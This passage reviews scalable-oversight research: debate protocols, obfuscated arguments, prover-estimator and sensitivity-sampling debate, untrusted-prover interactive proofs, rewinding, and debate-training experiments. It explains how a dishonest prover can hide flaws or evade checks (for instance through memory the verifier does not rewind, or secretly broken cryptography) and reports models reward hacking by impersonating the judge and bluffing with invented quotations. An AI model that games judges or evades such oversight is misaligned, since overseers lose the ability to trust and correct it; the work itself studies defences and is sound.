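The protocol works when an efficient honest debater can write out the full computation, or a full justification for a proposed solution, in steps that a person could check. A long contract qualifies if careful readers could in principle verify every passage. This covers the problems in MA, with human judgment as an oracle. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that debate could be reliable for such problems, but under the new protocol the judge no longer has to read the whole argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this class of problems as more limited than the one the original debate proposal covers.

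The protocol leaves out conclusions that an AI system reaches through learned shortcuts and can't justify at a feasible length. Since AI systems and people both perform computations, people should arguably be able to follow any AI computation with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps, but Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) point out in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that even this increase can be far too large. A language model might answer quickly using patterns from its training data, while a justification in human terms would be about as long as the data.

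The theorems also assume that debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. The model includes random disagreement between people but not systematic human error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the protocol can be extended to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

### A second oracle for machine intuition

Brown-Cohen and Irving use two oracles, because a single oracle for human judgment can't represent what the debaters themselves know. H stands for human judgment, and D for what the debaters can answer using their learned shortcuts. Each oracle can reply "yes", "no" or "don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. A known program can expand any query to D into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

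Suppose a computation consults D 1,000 times, and expanding each query takes another 1,000 steps. A complete transcript that people could judge would have about a million steps. A recursive debate seems to need only 2,000. Alice writes out the first 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands it into another 1,000. Bob then picks one of the new steps for the judge to check. With three levels, the debate would take 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

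This saving disappears if D can't answer the questions. Alice can give definite answers to 1,000 questions for which D would output "don't know", and perhaps only one of her answers is wrong. Bob has the same D, so he can't tell which answer to dispute. He would have to expand all 1,000, which again takes about a million steps. The questions about intervals in the RSA-2048 example are of this kind.

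Brown-Cohen and Irving consider letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she bluffs. But the test question has to look like the original one, or Alice could admit ignorance on the test and still bluff in the debate.

For some problems, Bob can't create a suitable test. Proof-of-work puzzles, the kind Bitcoin miners solve, are an example, because it is hard to produce even one together with its solution. Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know exactly which problems their approach could handle. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, instead requires arguments that remain correct when individual steps contain small errors.

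## Debate over arguments that tolerate small errors

An obfuscated argument works because one hidden flaw is enough to overturn the conclusion. Suppose instead that Alice says a drug works because most of the 99 published studies are sound and support it, and she claims that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is wrong, fewer than 50 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are bad. Bob may not know which ones, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one-in-four chance of picking a bad one, and the judge then has only that study to examine.

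Two protocols use this idea. Both let the debaters break a question into smaller and smaller parts, as in the original debate proposal, but neither requires Bob to find the flaw. Instead, Alice may use only arguments whose conclusion still holds despite small errors in the parts.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed the first protocol in 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, splits up the claim, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. Alice also chooses which part to debate next, a choice that earlier protocols gave to Bob. A debate runs as follows:

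1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into q subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
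4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies a rule fixed in advance, such as "true if most of the subclaims are true". Alice gains the difference between the result and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
6. After d splits, Alice again says which way Bob is wrong. A person judges the last claim, and she gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability.

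Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error, which a July 2026 revision fixed by changing which of Bob's probabilities the protocol uses.

The guarantee depends on a number ρ that measures how fragile an argument is. A split is ρ-stable if

Pr[the conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρε

whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100. If an error falls on one step at random, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly fails.

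### What a lie costs

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the initial reward is 1/256. The differences in the three rounds then have weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the difference from the person's verdict has a weight of 1.

Suppose Alice truthfully answers yes, and Bob gives that answer a probability of 0. This spares him the 1/256 that an honest Bob would lose. If he then gives correct probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the answer is yes, and Alice wins 1/64 from him for having said that 0 was too low. To avoid this loss, Bob needs probabilities that imply "no". Because the argument is 4-stable, he must then be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. To stay consistent through the next two splits, he has to be off by at least 1/16 and then 1/64. He loses that 1/64 when the person gives a verdict, and although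 he can spread the loss over several rounds, he can't reduce it.

Now suppose that Alice is lying and has obfuscated her argument. She splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. This is consistent with his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. If she picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero.

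A dishonest Bob can give the same answer when Alice has a correct 100-step proof. He says that the conclusion is false and that one step is wrong, but that he doesn't know which. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 1% wrong about each step. After three such splits, his error on the last claim is one in a million, so Alice gains only a millionth from honesty, whereas she would have gained at least 1/256 with a 4-stable argument. Detecting so small an advantage in training would take about a million debates.

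The protocol therefore needs stable arguments to be useful. If Alice has only a fragile argument, the protocol may fail to reward a true answer, but Bob can still keep her from gaining from a false one.

### A good estimator that nobody can build directly

In general, Bob doesn't know the right probabilities. The proof shows that he can give probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. It starts with even odds for every combination of answers. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts his probabilities to make that test fail. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works, and Alice can't predict Bob's errors well enough to benefit from them.

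Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The procedure proves only that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, and training still has to find it. AISI suspects that constructing the estimator always takes exponential time, and has asked researchers to prove this or find a counterexample.

The estimator also depends on Alice's strategy, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice (the leader) commits to a strategy and Bob (the follower) plays the best reply to it. Alice chooses the strategy that does best against Bob's replies. To approximate this in training, *Avoiding Obfuscation* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

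Suppose that, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice's arguments are stable and she can answer every subclaim. Then in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This guarantee is average-case and does not identify the questions she gets wrong. Its conditions are also demanding. With ρ = 3, three splits and ε = 1%, they may fail on at most one question in 8,100, and Alice is then guaranteed to be right on more than 95% of questions.

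The proven bound on the estimator's size is large too. It is of order

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits and η, the reward that Alice can still gain by lying, is ε/ρ^(d+1). If each claim splits into nine parts, the bound in this example comes to about 7 × 10^17 times n, ignoring constant factors, although the whole argument ends in only 729 claims. A much smaller estimator might work, but the theorem doesn't show that one does.

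*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the protocol in plainer terms. A reader of the post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the result needs Bob to know what Alice knows, for instance because both are copies of the same model. A stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents on the prover-estimator game and found that they settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited weaknesses in the estimator. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, note more generally that training can fail to find a winning honest strategy even when one exists, and prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many errors in what the debaters learn.

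### Sampling where the argument is sensitive

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Bob no longer estimates anything:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into q sub-questions and answers each of them. If her answers don't imply the answer she gave to the question, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses.
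4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-question at random, choosing more often those that matter more to the conclusion. They return to step 2 with that sub-question.
5. After d splits, a person checks Alice's last answer. She wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong.

The measure of sensitivity in step 3 is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask to compute something. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Bob gives each answer i a weight t_i of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

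ρ = min Σ t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Bob picks sub-question i with probability t_i/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the conclusion. The weights t_i in that block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a sub-question she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

When two thirds of the papers support a claim that needs a majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must be bad for the claim to fail. A sixth is a quarter of two thirds, so ρ = 4. With 99 papers, rounding makes ρ slightly smaller.

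| Alice's argument | Fewest false answers that could overturn it | ρ | Chance that one pick finds a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1.98 | At least 51% |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

In the third row, Bob has to check all 50 papers to be sure. If the agreed limit on ρ is 4, he can instead point out how narrow the majority is, and Alice loses.

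The difference grows with each level. If every claim splits into 99 parts and the debate has three levels, a person would have to answer 99³ = 970,299 questions to check the full argument. With ρ = 4, a single run of the protocol catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 293 independent runs, each ending in one human judgment, raise that probability to at least 99%.

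This calculation assumes an accurate judge. In theory, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves that Alice gave a wrong answer. But if the judge made random errors on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice would lose about three of the 293 runs, so a single loss would no longer prove that she gave a wrong answer.

The number ρ is also the smallest constant for which the split is stable in the earlier sense, so the new protocol needs the same kind of argument as prover-estimator debate. But its guarantees are stronger, since the bound on catching a false answer is worst-case and so holds for each question separately.

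Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning a player can use it without knowing what the other will do. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins against any Bob, and Bob's sampling works against any Alice, even one who knows things he doesn't. For Bob, this strictly holds only over repeated debates, because in a single debate he would do better than sampling if he knew where the flaw was. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable with a dominant strategy than with a Stackelberg equilibrium.

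Finally, the protocol does not use the probability estimates, the rising stakes or the estimator that nobody can construct. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could play his role. This brings the protocol close to an interactive proof with one prover. The robustness that Chen, Kalai and Xi require in that setting is a special case of a low ρ.

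### Why no black-box protocol does better

Li and colleagues also prove that the cost of about ρ^d is unavoidable when human judgment is a black box that the protocol can only question. They allow a checker to see the full tree of sub-questions and to combine the efforts of the judge and an honest Bob. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs at least

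(1 − 2δ) × ρ^d

human judgments to be right with probability 1 − δ. For 99% confidence with ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 63 judgments.

This is because the checker can't examine every answer. For any way of choosing questions, there is a set of final answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were different, but that receives on average at most a fraction 1/ρ^d of the checker's questions. If people's opinions differed on exactly those questions, the right conclusion would change, but a checker that asked ten questions would notice with probability at most 10/ρ^d.

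The bound is instance-wise, meaning it applies to the particular argument being checked, not only to the hardest argument of its kind. A different argument for the same conclusion might have a lower ρ and take less work to check. The proof also assumes that the final questions are all different, since 99 copies of one question would need only one answer.

Doubly-efficient debate asks a person only one question here. This is consistent with the bound because the bound also includes Bob's questions, and Bob has to go through about q^d steps.

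To do better, a protocol would have to use something that the model leaves out. It could exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. It could also open the black box, as Shamir's proof does, but Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgment.

### Which questions have stable arguments

Stable arguments are most likely where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion and none is decisive, as in much of empirical science and law. Code review can work this way too. Bob may not be able to tell which function has a bug, but Alice can provide enough overlapping tests that the program probably works even if some of the tests are poor.

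A claim that something is true of every part does not tolerate even one exception. A contract is fair only if none of its clauses is ruinous, and a plan is safe only if none of its steps causes a catastrophe. If each part is checked separately, such a claim has a ρ equal to the number of parts. Li and colleagues defend the limit on ρ by arguing that people should distrust any argument that combines many fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That is a good reason to reject the argument, but people still need to know whether the contract is fair.

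Long proofs have the same structure. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for the rest. This would help if most important questions divide into formal mathematics and claims with plenty of separate evidence, but a long chain of informal judgments is neither.

Many arguments also mix the two kinds of step. AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point. For instance, Alice may have to interpret a vague question before she presents her evidence, and a wrong interpretation would ruin everything that follows. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume such steps are known to everyone, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

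A fragile argument can become stable if each claim in it has enough independent evidence. This is a form of majority voting, which von Neumann used to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and mistakenly assuming independence affects safety as well as usefulness. If 66 studies all rely on the same faulty dataset and the judge can't see the fault, they provide little more support than one study. AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by supplying a lot of evidence that only looks independent. It lists recognising independence in practice as an open problem, and asks whether oversight protocols could themselves help to do this.

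Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims. Irving notes in the 2025 discussion that stability would be easy to get without this requirement, because rewriting a problem as polynomials over a finite field always produces plenty of redundant evidence. In problems that rely on human judgment, that evidence would consist of answers to meaningless questions.

Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the mathematics in a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving but did not think it should change anyone's view of the problem much. Barnes thinks the difficulty was always to tell long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol that rejects both doesn't solve the original examples. Barnes also thinks it is easy to find things that a model has learned but can't support with a compact, stable argument, and cites Christiano's example of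 a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated texts. But such cases may be rare. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

Nobody has measured how often stable arguments exist for questions that people want AI to answer. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposes a test in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem and the judge can't. They debate whether the proof uses a particular earlier result. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one must argue over which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau chose the task as a stand-in for research advice, and says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

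## Interactive proofs that do not need an honest prover

Debate works only if one of two equally able models argues for the truth. But *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* points out that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted. In 2026, cryptographers designed protocols with a single untrusted prover. These protocols rely instead on assumptions about the computation, the oracle or the prover's memory.

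### Computations that depend on every answer

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can be efficient for every computation that consults an oracle. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and passes only if a person would approve all of them. The verifier should ask that person about at most 30 clauses.

Suppose that one clause is bad. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program and give it the false input that the person approves every clause. The program then sends the same messages it would send for a good contract, so the verifier can detect the lie only by asking the person about the bad clause. If the bad clause is placed at random, a verifier that asks about thirty clauses misses it 97% of the time.

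The theorem uses a random function as the oracle so that each answer is independent of the others. According to Chiesa, it holds even if the protocol has many rounds and the cheating prover has to run in polynomial time.

### Why spot checks suffice for robust computations

Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust. A computation that makes ℓ oracle queries is ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same no matter how up to εℓ of the answers are changed. A changed answer may affect which queries the computation makes later. The answers to those new queries are true unless they are changed too, and only changed answers count toward the εℓ limit.

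For example, suppose a computation relies on people's answers to 1,000 questions, and its conclusion would still be correct if any 50 of those answers were wrong, so ε is 5%. The prover lists all the questions and answers. If its conclusion is false, more than 5% of the listed answers must be wrong. If the verifier asks people 90 of the questions, chosen at random, the chance that it finds no wrong answers is less than 1%. 90 checks would also be enough for a million questions with the same ε.

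Robustness plays the same role here as low fractional block sensitivity does in debate, but no opponent has to calculate where to look.

The verifier must also check that the listed answers lead to the claimed conclusion, but it has too few resources to run the computation. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which it reads a few entries of a long string and rejects, with high probability, any string that is far from every string that would justify the claim. If the computation submits all its questions at once, they depend only on the input, and a standard interactive proof can confirm that the prover listed the right questions.

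### A checksum that fixes the prover's story

In many computations, later questions depend on earlier answers. To check a question from the second batch, the verifier needs the first batch of answers, which it never reads in full. The proof of proximity shows only that some list close to the true first batch of answers leads to that question. There may be many such lists, so the prover could switch between them after seeing which question the verifier will check.

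To prevent this, the prover has to send a checksum of every batch at the start. Suppose the true list is 4, 7, 2, and the prover could include one false entry without being caught. The checksum might be two numbers, the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position. The lists 5, 7, 2 and 4, 8, 2 each have one false entry and both add up to 14, but their weighted sums are 25 and 26. No two lists with at most one false entry share both sums, so a prover that has sent 14 and 25 is committed to 5, 7, 2.

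The real protocol uses the same idea with an error-correcting code and needs about two such sums for each false entry it allows. The prover can still commit to a list with a few false entries, but these cannot change the conclusion if the computation is robust.

Another version replaces the checksums with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the whole list. The prover sends the fingerprint, proves that it knows a matching list that leads to the conclusion, and reveals 2/ε entries that the verifier picks at random. The prover cannot change an entry after sending the fingerprint unless it can find two lists with the same fingerprint. With ε at 5%, the verifier checks 40 answers. If more than 5% of the answers in the list are wrong, the chance that the verifier finds no wrong answer is at most 13.5%. Repeating the protocol lowers this chance.

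### What the protocols cost

In the table, n is the length of the input, D is the depth of the computation (the longest chain of steps that depend on one another), and d is the number of batches of questions. The figures leave out constants, most logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on the desired level of security.

| Setting | Limit on the cheating prover | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
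|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one batch | None | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, several batches | None | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with hashing | Polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 | n | log n |

In the first two rows, saving human effort can require a lot of computer time. With a million questions in one batch, a depth of 100 and an ε of 5%, the verifier asks people roughly 20 questions, but the term εℓD comes to five million steps. A computation that tolerates 5% of answers being wrong also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier could run the protocol with that smaller value. The term then falls to 10,000 steps, but the number of questions rises to roughly 10,000.

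The protocol in the last row doesn't require robustness, but it does require the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to a polynomial G, where G(i) is the i-th question, and a polynomial F, where F(i) is its answer. If every answer is right, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) at every point u, including points that correspond to no question. The verifier checks this equality at one random u, which almost always exposes a wrong F for the same reason that random tests catch lies in Shamir's proof.

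People can't answer questions at such in-between points, but a database can be queried there because any database can be extended to a polynomial. Chen and colleagues suggest the web as an example. Someone trustworthy would still have to compute the extension, and a single value generally depends on every entry in the database.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that one mistake could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but a prover can concentrate its lies. If 99 people judge each clause of a 1,000-clause contract, changing 50 of the 99,000 answers is enough to reverse the verdict on one clause. Then ε is about 0.05%, and the verifier would need about 2,000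 questions to check the contract.

They leave open which realistic tasks are robust. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation it checks, so the protocols don't yet cover tasks that people cannot specify step by step.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi stop the prover from changing its story without using either checksums or hashing. Their rewindable proofs rely on the verifier's control of the machine that runs the model:

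1. The model works out the oracle's answers and every intermediate result, encodes them in one long string, and keeps the string in memory.
2. The verifier saves the model's state.
3. To read an entry, the verifier restores the saved state and asks for that entry alone. It does this again for every entry it wants.
4. From these entries, it checks that the string is close to the encoding of a valid computation with the claimed output.
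5. It picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers their answers from the string with the model's help, and compares them with the oracle's own.

The model's answer for entry 402 can't depend on the verifier's earlier request for entry 17. Its reply to each possible request is therefore fixed as soon as the verifier saves the state, as if it had already given the verifier the whole string. Cross-examination in debate uses separate copies of a debater for a similar purpose.

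The verifier reads the description of the computation only once. After that, checking each new input takes about n + m + 1/ε steps, where m is the length of the output. The honest prover's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. Soundness holds even if a cheating prover has unlimited computing power.

For the guarantee to hold, restoring the model to a saved state must erase everything it learned after the save. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* stresses that soundness fails if a cheating prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that can write to a file or leave a message for another model has such storage. The oracle must not serve as memory either, so its answers cannot depend on earlier questions. If the model uses random numbers, the saved state has to include them.

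In principle, two provers who can't communicate could serve the same purpose, since one's answers could be used to check the other's consistency. But the standard conversion greatly weakens the guarantee. For example, if a rewindable proof accepts false claims at most a third of the time and asks the prover for 100 entries, the resulting two-prover proof is only guaranteed to accept false claims at most 99.3% of the time.

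### Experiments with rewinding

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle was a classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels, built like the judge in that experiment. Each computation showed it many random six-pixel views of one picture and checked whether most of the classifier's guesses matched a proposed digit. The prover was a purpose-built program, not a language model.

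The table gives medians over up to 50 pictures. The last two columns compare the verifier's and the prover's times with the time needed to run the computation directly.

| Views of the picture | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Time to run directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 (256) | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 times as long | 4,809 times as long |
| 2^14 | 75 | 3.7 microseconds | 172 times | 237 times |
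| 2^20 | 76 | 238 microseconds | 4.0 times | 65 times |
| 2^22 | 76 | 953 microseconds | 1.2 times | 61 times |
| 2^24 | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 2^26 (67 million) | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of questions hardly changes because ε stays near 0.31. At that value, about 76 random checks reduce the chance of missing every lie to roughly one in 2^41. The verifier starts to save time at about seven million views. With a slow oracle it would do so at far fewer views, but in this test both sides looked up the classifier's answers in a table, which is fast.

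Guan and colleagues made the task easy by choosing pictures with a clear majority, so the results don't show that realistic tasks are robust. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these computations did neither. The timings also leave out the time needed to save and restore the prover, although restoring a large model means copying its state for every entry the verifier reads.

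A second experiment measured how much prover time rewinding saves compared with cryptography. Flock is a fast proof system for checking batches of computations of BLAKE3, a standard hash function. It hashes the proof strings to prevent the prover from changing its answers. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's underlying proof but replaced this hashing with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest batch, the prover took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

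Part of the gain comes from a lower security target. Flock is designed for 128-bit security because an attacker can retry in private until a forgery works. A rewound prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees, so Guan and colleagues considered 40 bits enough. The test involved no oracle, so it measures only the overhead of the proof machinery.

### Avoiding cryptographic assumptions

Flock belongs to a family of proof systems called SNARGs, which blockchains already use. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* gives two reasons for not adopting an existing SNARG. Existing SNARGs can't handle oracles, and their soundness depends on unproven assumptions that AI increasingly threatens. The second reason matters especially for oversight, because the prover is a powerful AI model. If it found a way to break one of these assumptions, it could keep the method secret and use it to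 get false claims accepted.

An attack on HAWK in July 2026 shows that this concern is realistic. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which was found with the model Claude Mythos Preview and significantly weakens the scheme. Paganini's *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (2026) reports that the model worked mostly autonomously and succeeded where two years of expert review had not.

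The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic's announcement. According to the designers, the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover an equivalent secret key by lattice reduction. The time for lattice reduction grows exponentially with the block size, so halving the block size cuts the time to roughly its square root. The attack affected no system in use.

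Guan and colleagues themselves cite results from October 2026 about more basic assumptions. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, needs time exponential in n. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) comes with a formal version in Lean. Researchers in Bochum then used the refutation to derive a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, the problem that much of today's encryption relies on.

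Such results don't necessarily make anything easier to break in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables, far more than any computer could store. Elliptic-curve cryptography may be at more immediate risk. By 4 December, the US National Security Agency had announced "recent discoveries" that weaken some systems in use. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, identifies those systems as elliptic-curve cryptography. On 5 December, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, still described the attacks as rumours.

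Chen and colleagues' faster protocol for robust computations relies on hash functions, which none of these results breaks. But anyone who uses the protocol has to trust that the model being examined can't break them either. With rewinding, developers instead have to trust their own isolation of the model, which they can at least inspect.

### Models trained to prove their answers

When a task is an ordinary program with no oracle, suitable interactive proofs often exist already, and the difficulty is getting a model to produce them. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models for this purpose in 2024. For example, a model that outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 can also output the equation 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must also divide their difference, so none can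 be larger than 53.

Work on self-proving models concentrates on training, whereas Chen and colleagues extend the range of computations that have such proofs.

### Checking work on confidential data

An overseer may also have to check conclusions drawn from data it isn't allowed to see. In an example from Chiesa and two co-authors, an AI system uses medical records to decide whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and checking the decision takes a physician's judgment. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the employer that the records support the conclusion without revealing anything else about them. In October 2026, Chiesa and co-authors proved that such proofs can't exist for every computation with an oracle, even if the verifier may run longer than the computation.

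Their proof uses a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, but keeps secret which one. With m = 20 there are about a million rows, and such a row exists about 63% of the time. When there is none, a cheating prover can pick any row and run the honest prover's program as if that row were all zeros. The verifier can catch this only by looking up an entry in the chosen row. A verifier that reliably catches the lie must therefore also look in the all-zero row when the claim is true, and its lookups then reveal the secret. Similarly, nobody can ask a laboratory to test a secret molecule without disclosing its structure.

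Debate doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the honest one knows it, the impossibility proof still applies.

Chiesa and co-authors avoid this limit by having the oracle sign its answers. The physician signs each judgment, and the AI system proves that it holds signed answers that support the conclusion, without showing them. This works for every computation with an oracle if the hash functions are secure and the signer is honest. It also allows efficient oversight without an honest opponent or a robust computation. But the AI system can't replace a signed answer with its own prediction, so the physician has to answer every question that the computation asks. The method saves time for the verifier but not for the physician.

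## What happens when trained models play the debate game

The theorems about debate assume nearly perfect debaters and a judge who is right about small questions. Experiments with language models test whether training produces such debaters and how well real judges perform. The most encouraging training result comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to win debates about competition-style mathematics in front of a weaker judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

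### Training against a weaker judge

One model played both debaters, solving a problem as Alice and then writing a short critique of the solution as Bob. The judge, a smaller, fixed model, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers did not use the correct answers in training, so they could use them to measure what the model had learned.

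For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob. She soon began reward hacking by exploiting the judge's errors. When training was 30% complete, she was impersonating the judge or the absent Bob about 90% of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

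This supports the theorems' assumption that training on the game can lead to true answers. The experiment also tested for the cycles that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. Matches between versions of Alice and Bob from points 5% of the training run apart showed no clear cycling, but a slower cycle could have gone unnoticed over so short a gap.

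The benefit depended on a limit on the length of critiques, which isn't part of the theory. In early trials Bob's critiques grew very long, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting him to 150 words fixed this, but it also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They describe a concurrent experiment with less capable models in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

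Even with the limit, Bob did not become honest. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more by attacking them, and late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his objections were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations. With this weaker judge, letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, where a reply made no difference.

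In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward Bob when he led the judge to the right verdict. Bob learned to do this only slowly, although a version trained only to classify solutions learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well. The theorems assume that a debater who can identify the correct answer can win by arguing for it, and this result suggests that real judges can make that difficult.

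The experiment did not test whether debate can break a long argument into pieces small enough to check, which is its main promise. The debates had at most one critique and one reply, and the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself.

### Training the prover-estimator game

Guan and Hou trained models to break up arguments. In their version of prover-estimator debate, small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) debated questions about long reading passages. Alice split the claim that an answer was right into subclaims, Bob assigned each one a probability, and a much stronger language model judged the last subclaim.

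Bob also learned from the stronger model's verdicts on subclaims, which is more direct help than the protocol gives him, but his accuracy still stayed around 60%. Training barely changed Alice, and her average reward remained near or below zero. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they should have supported.

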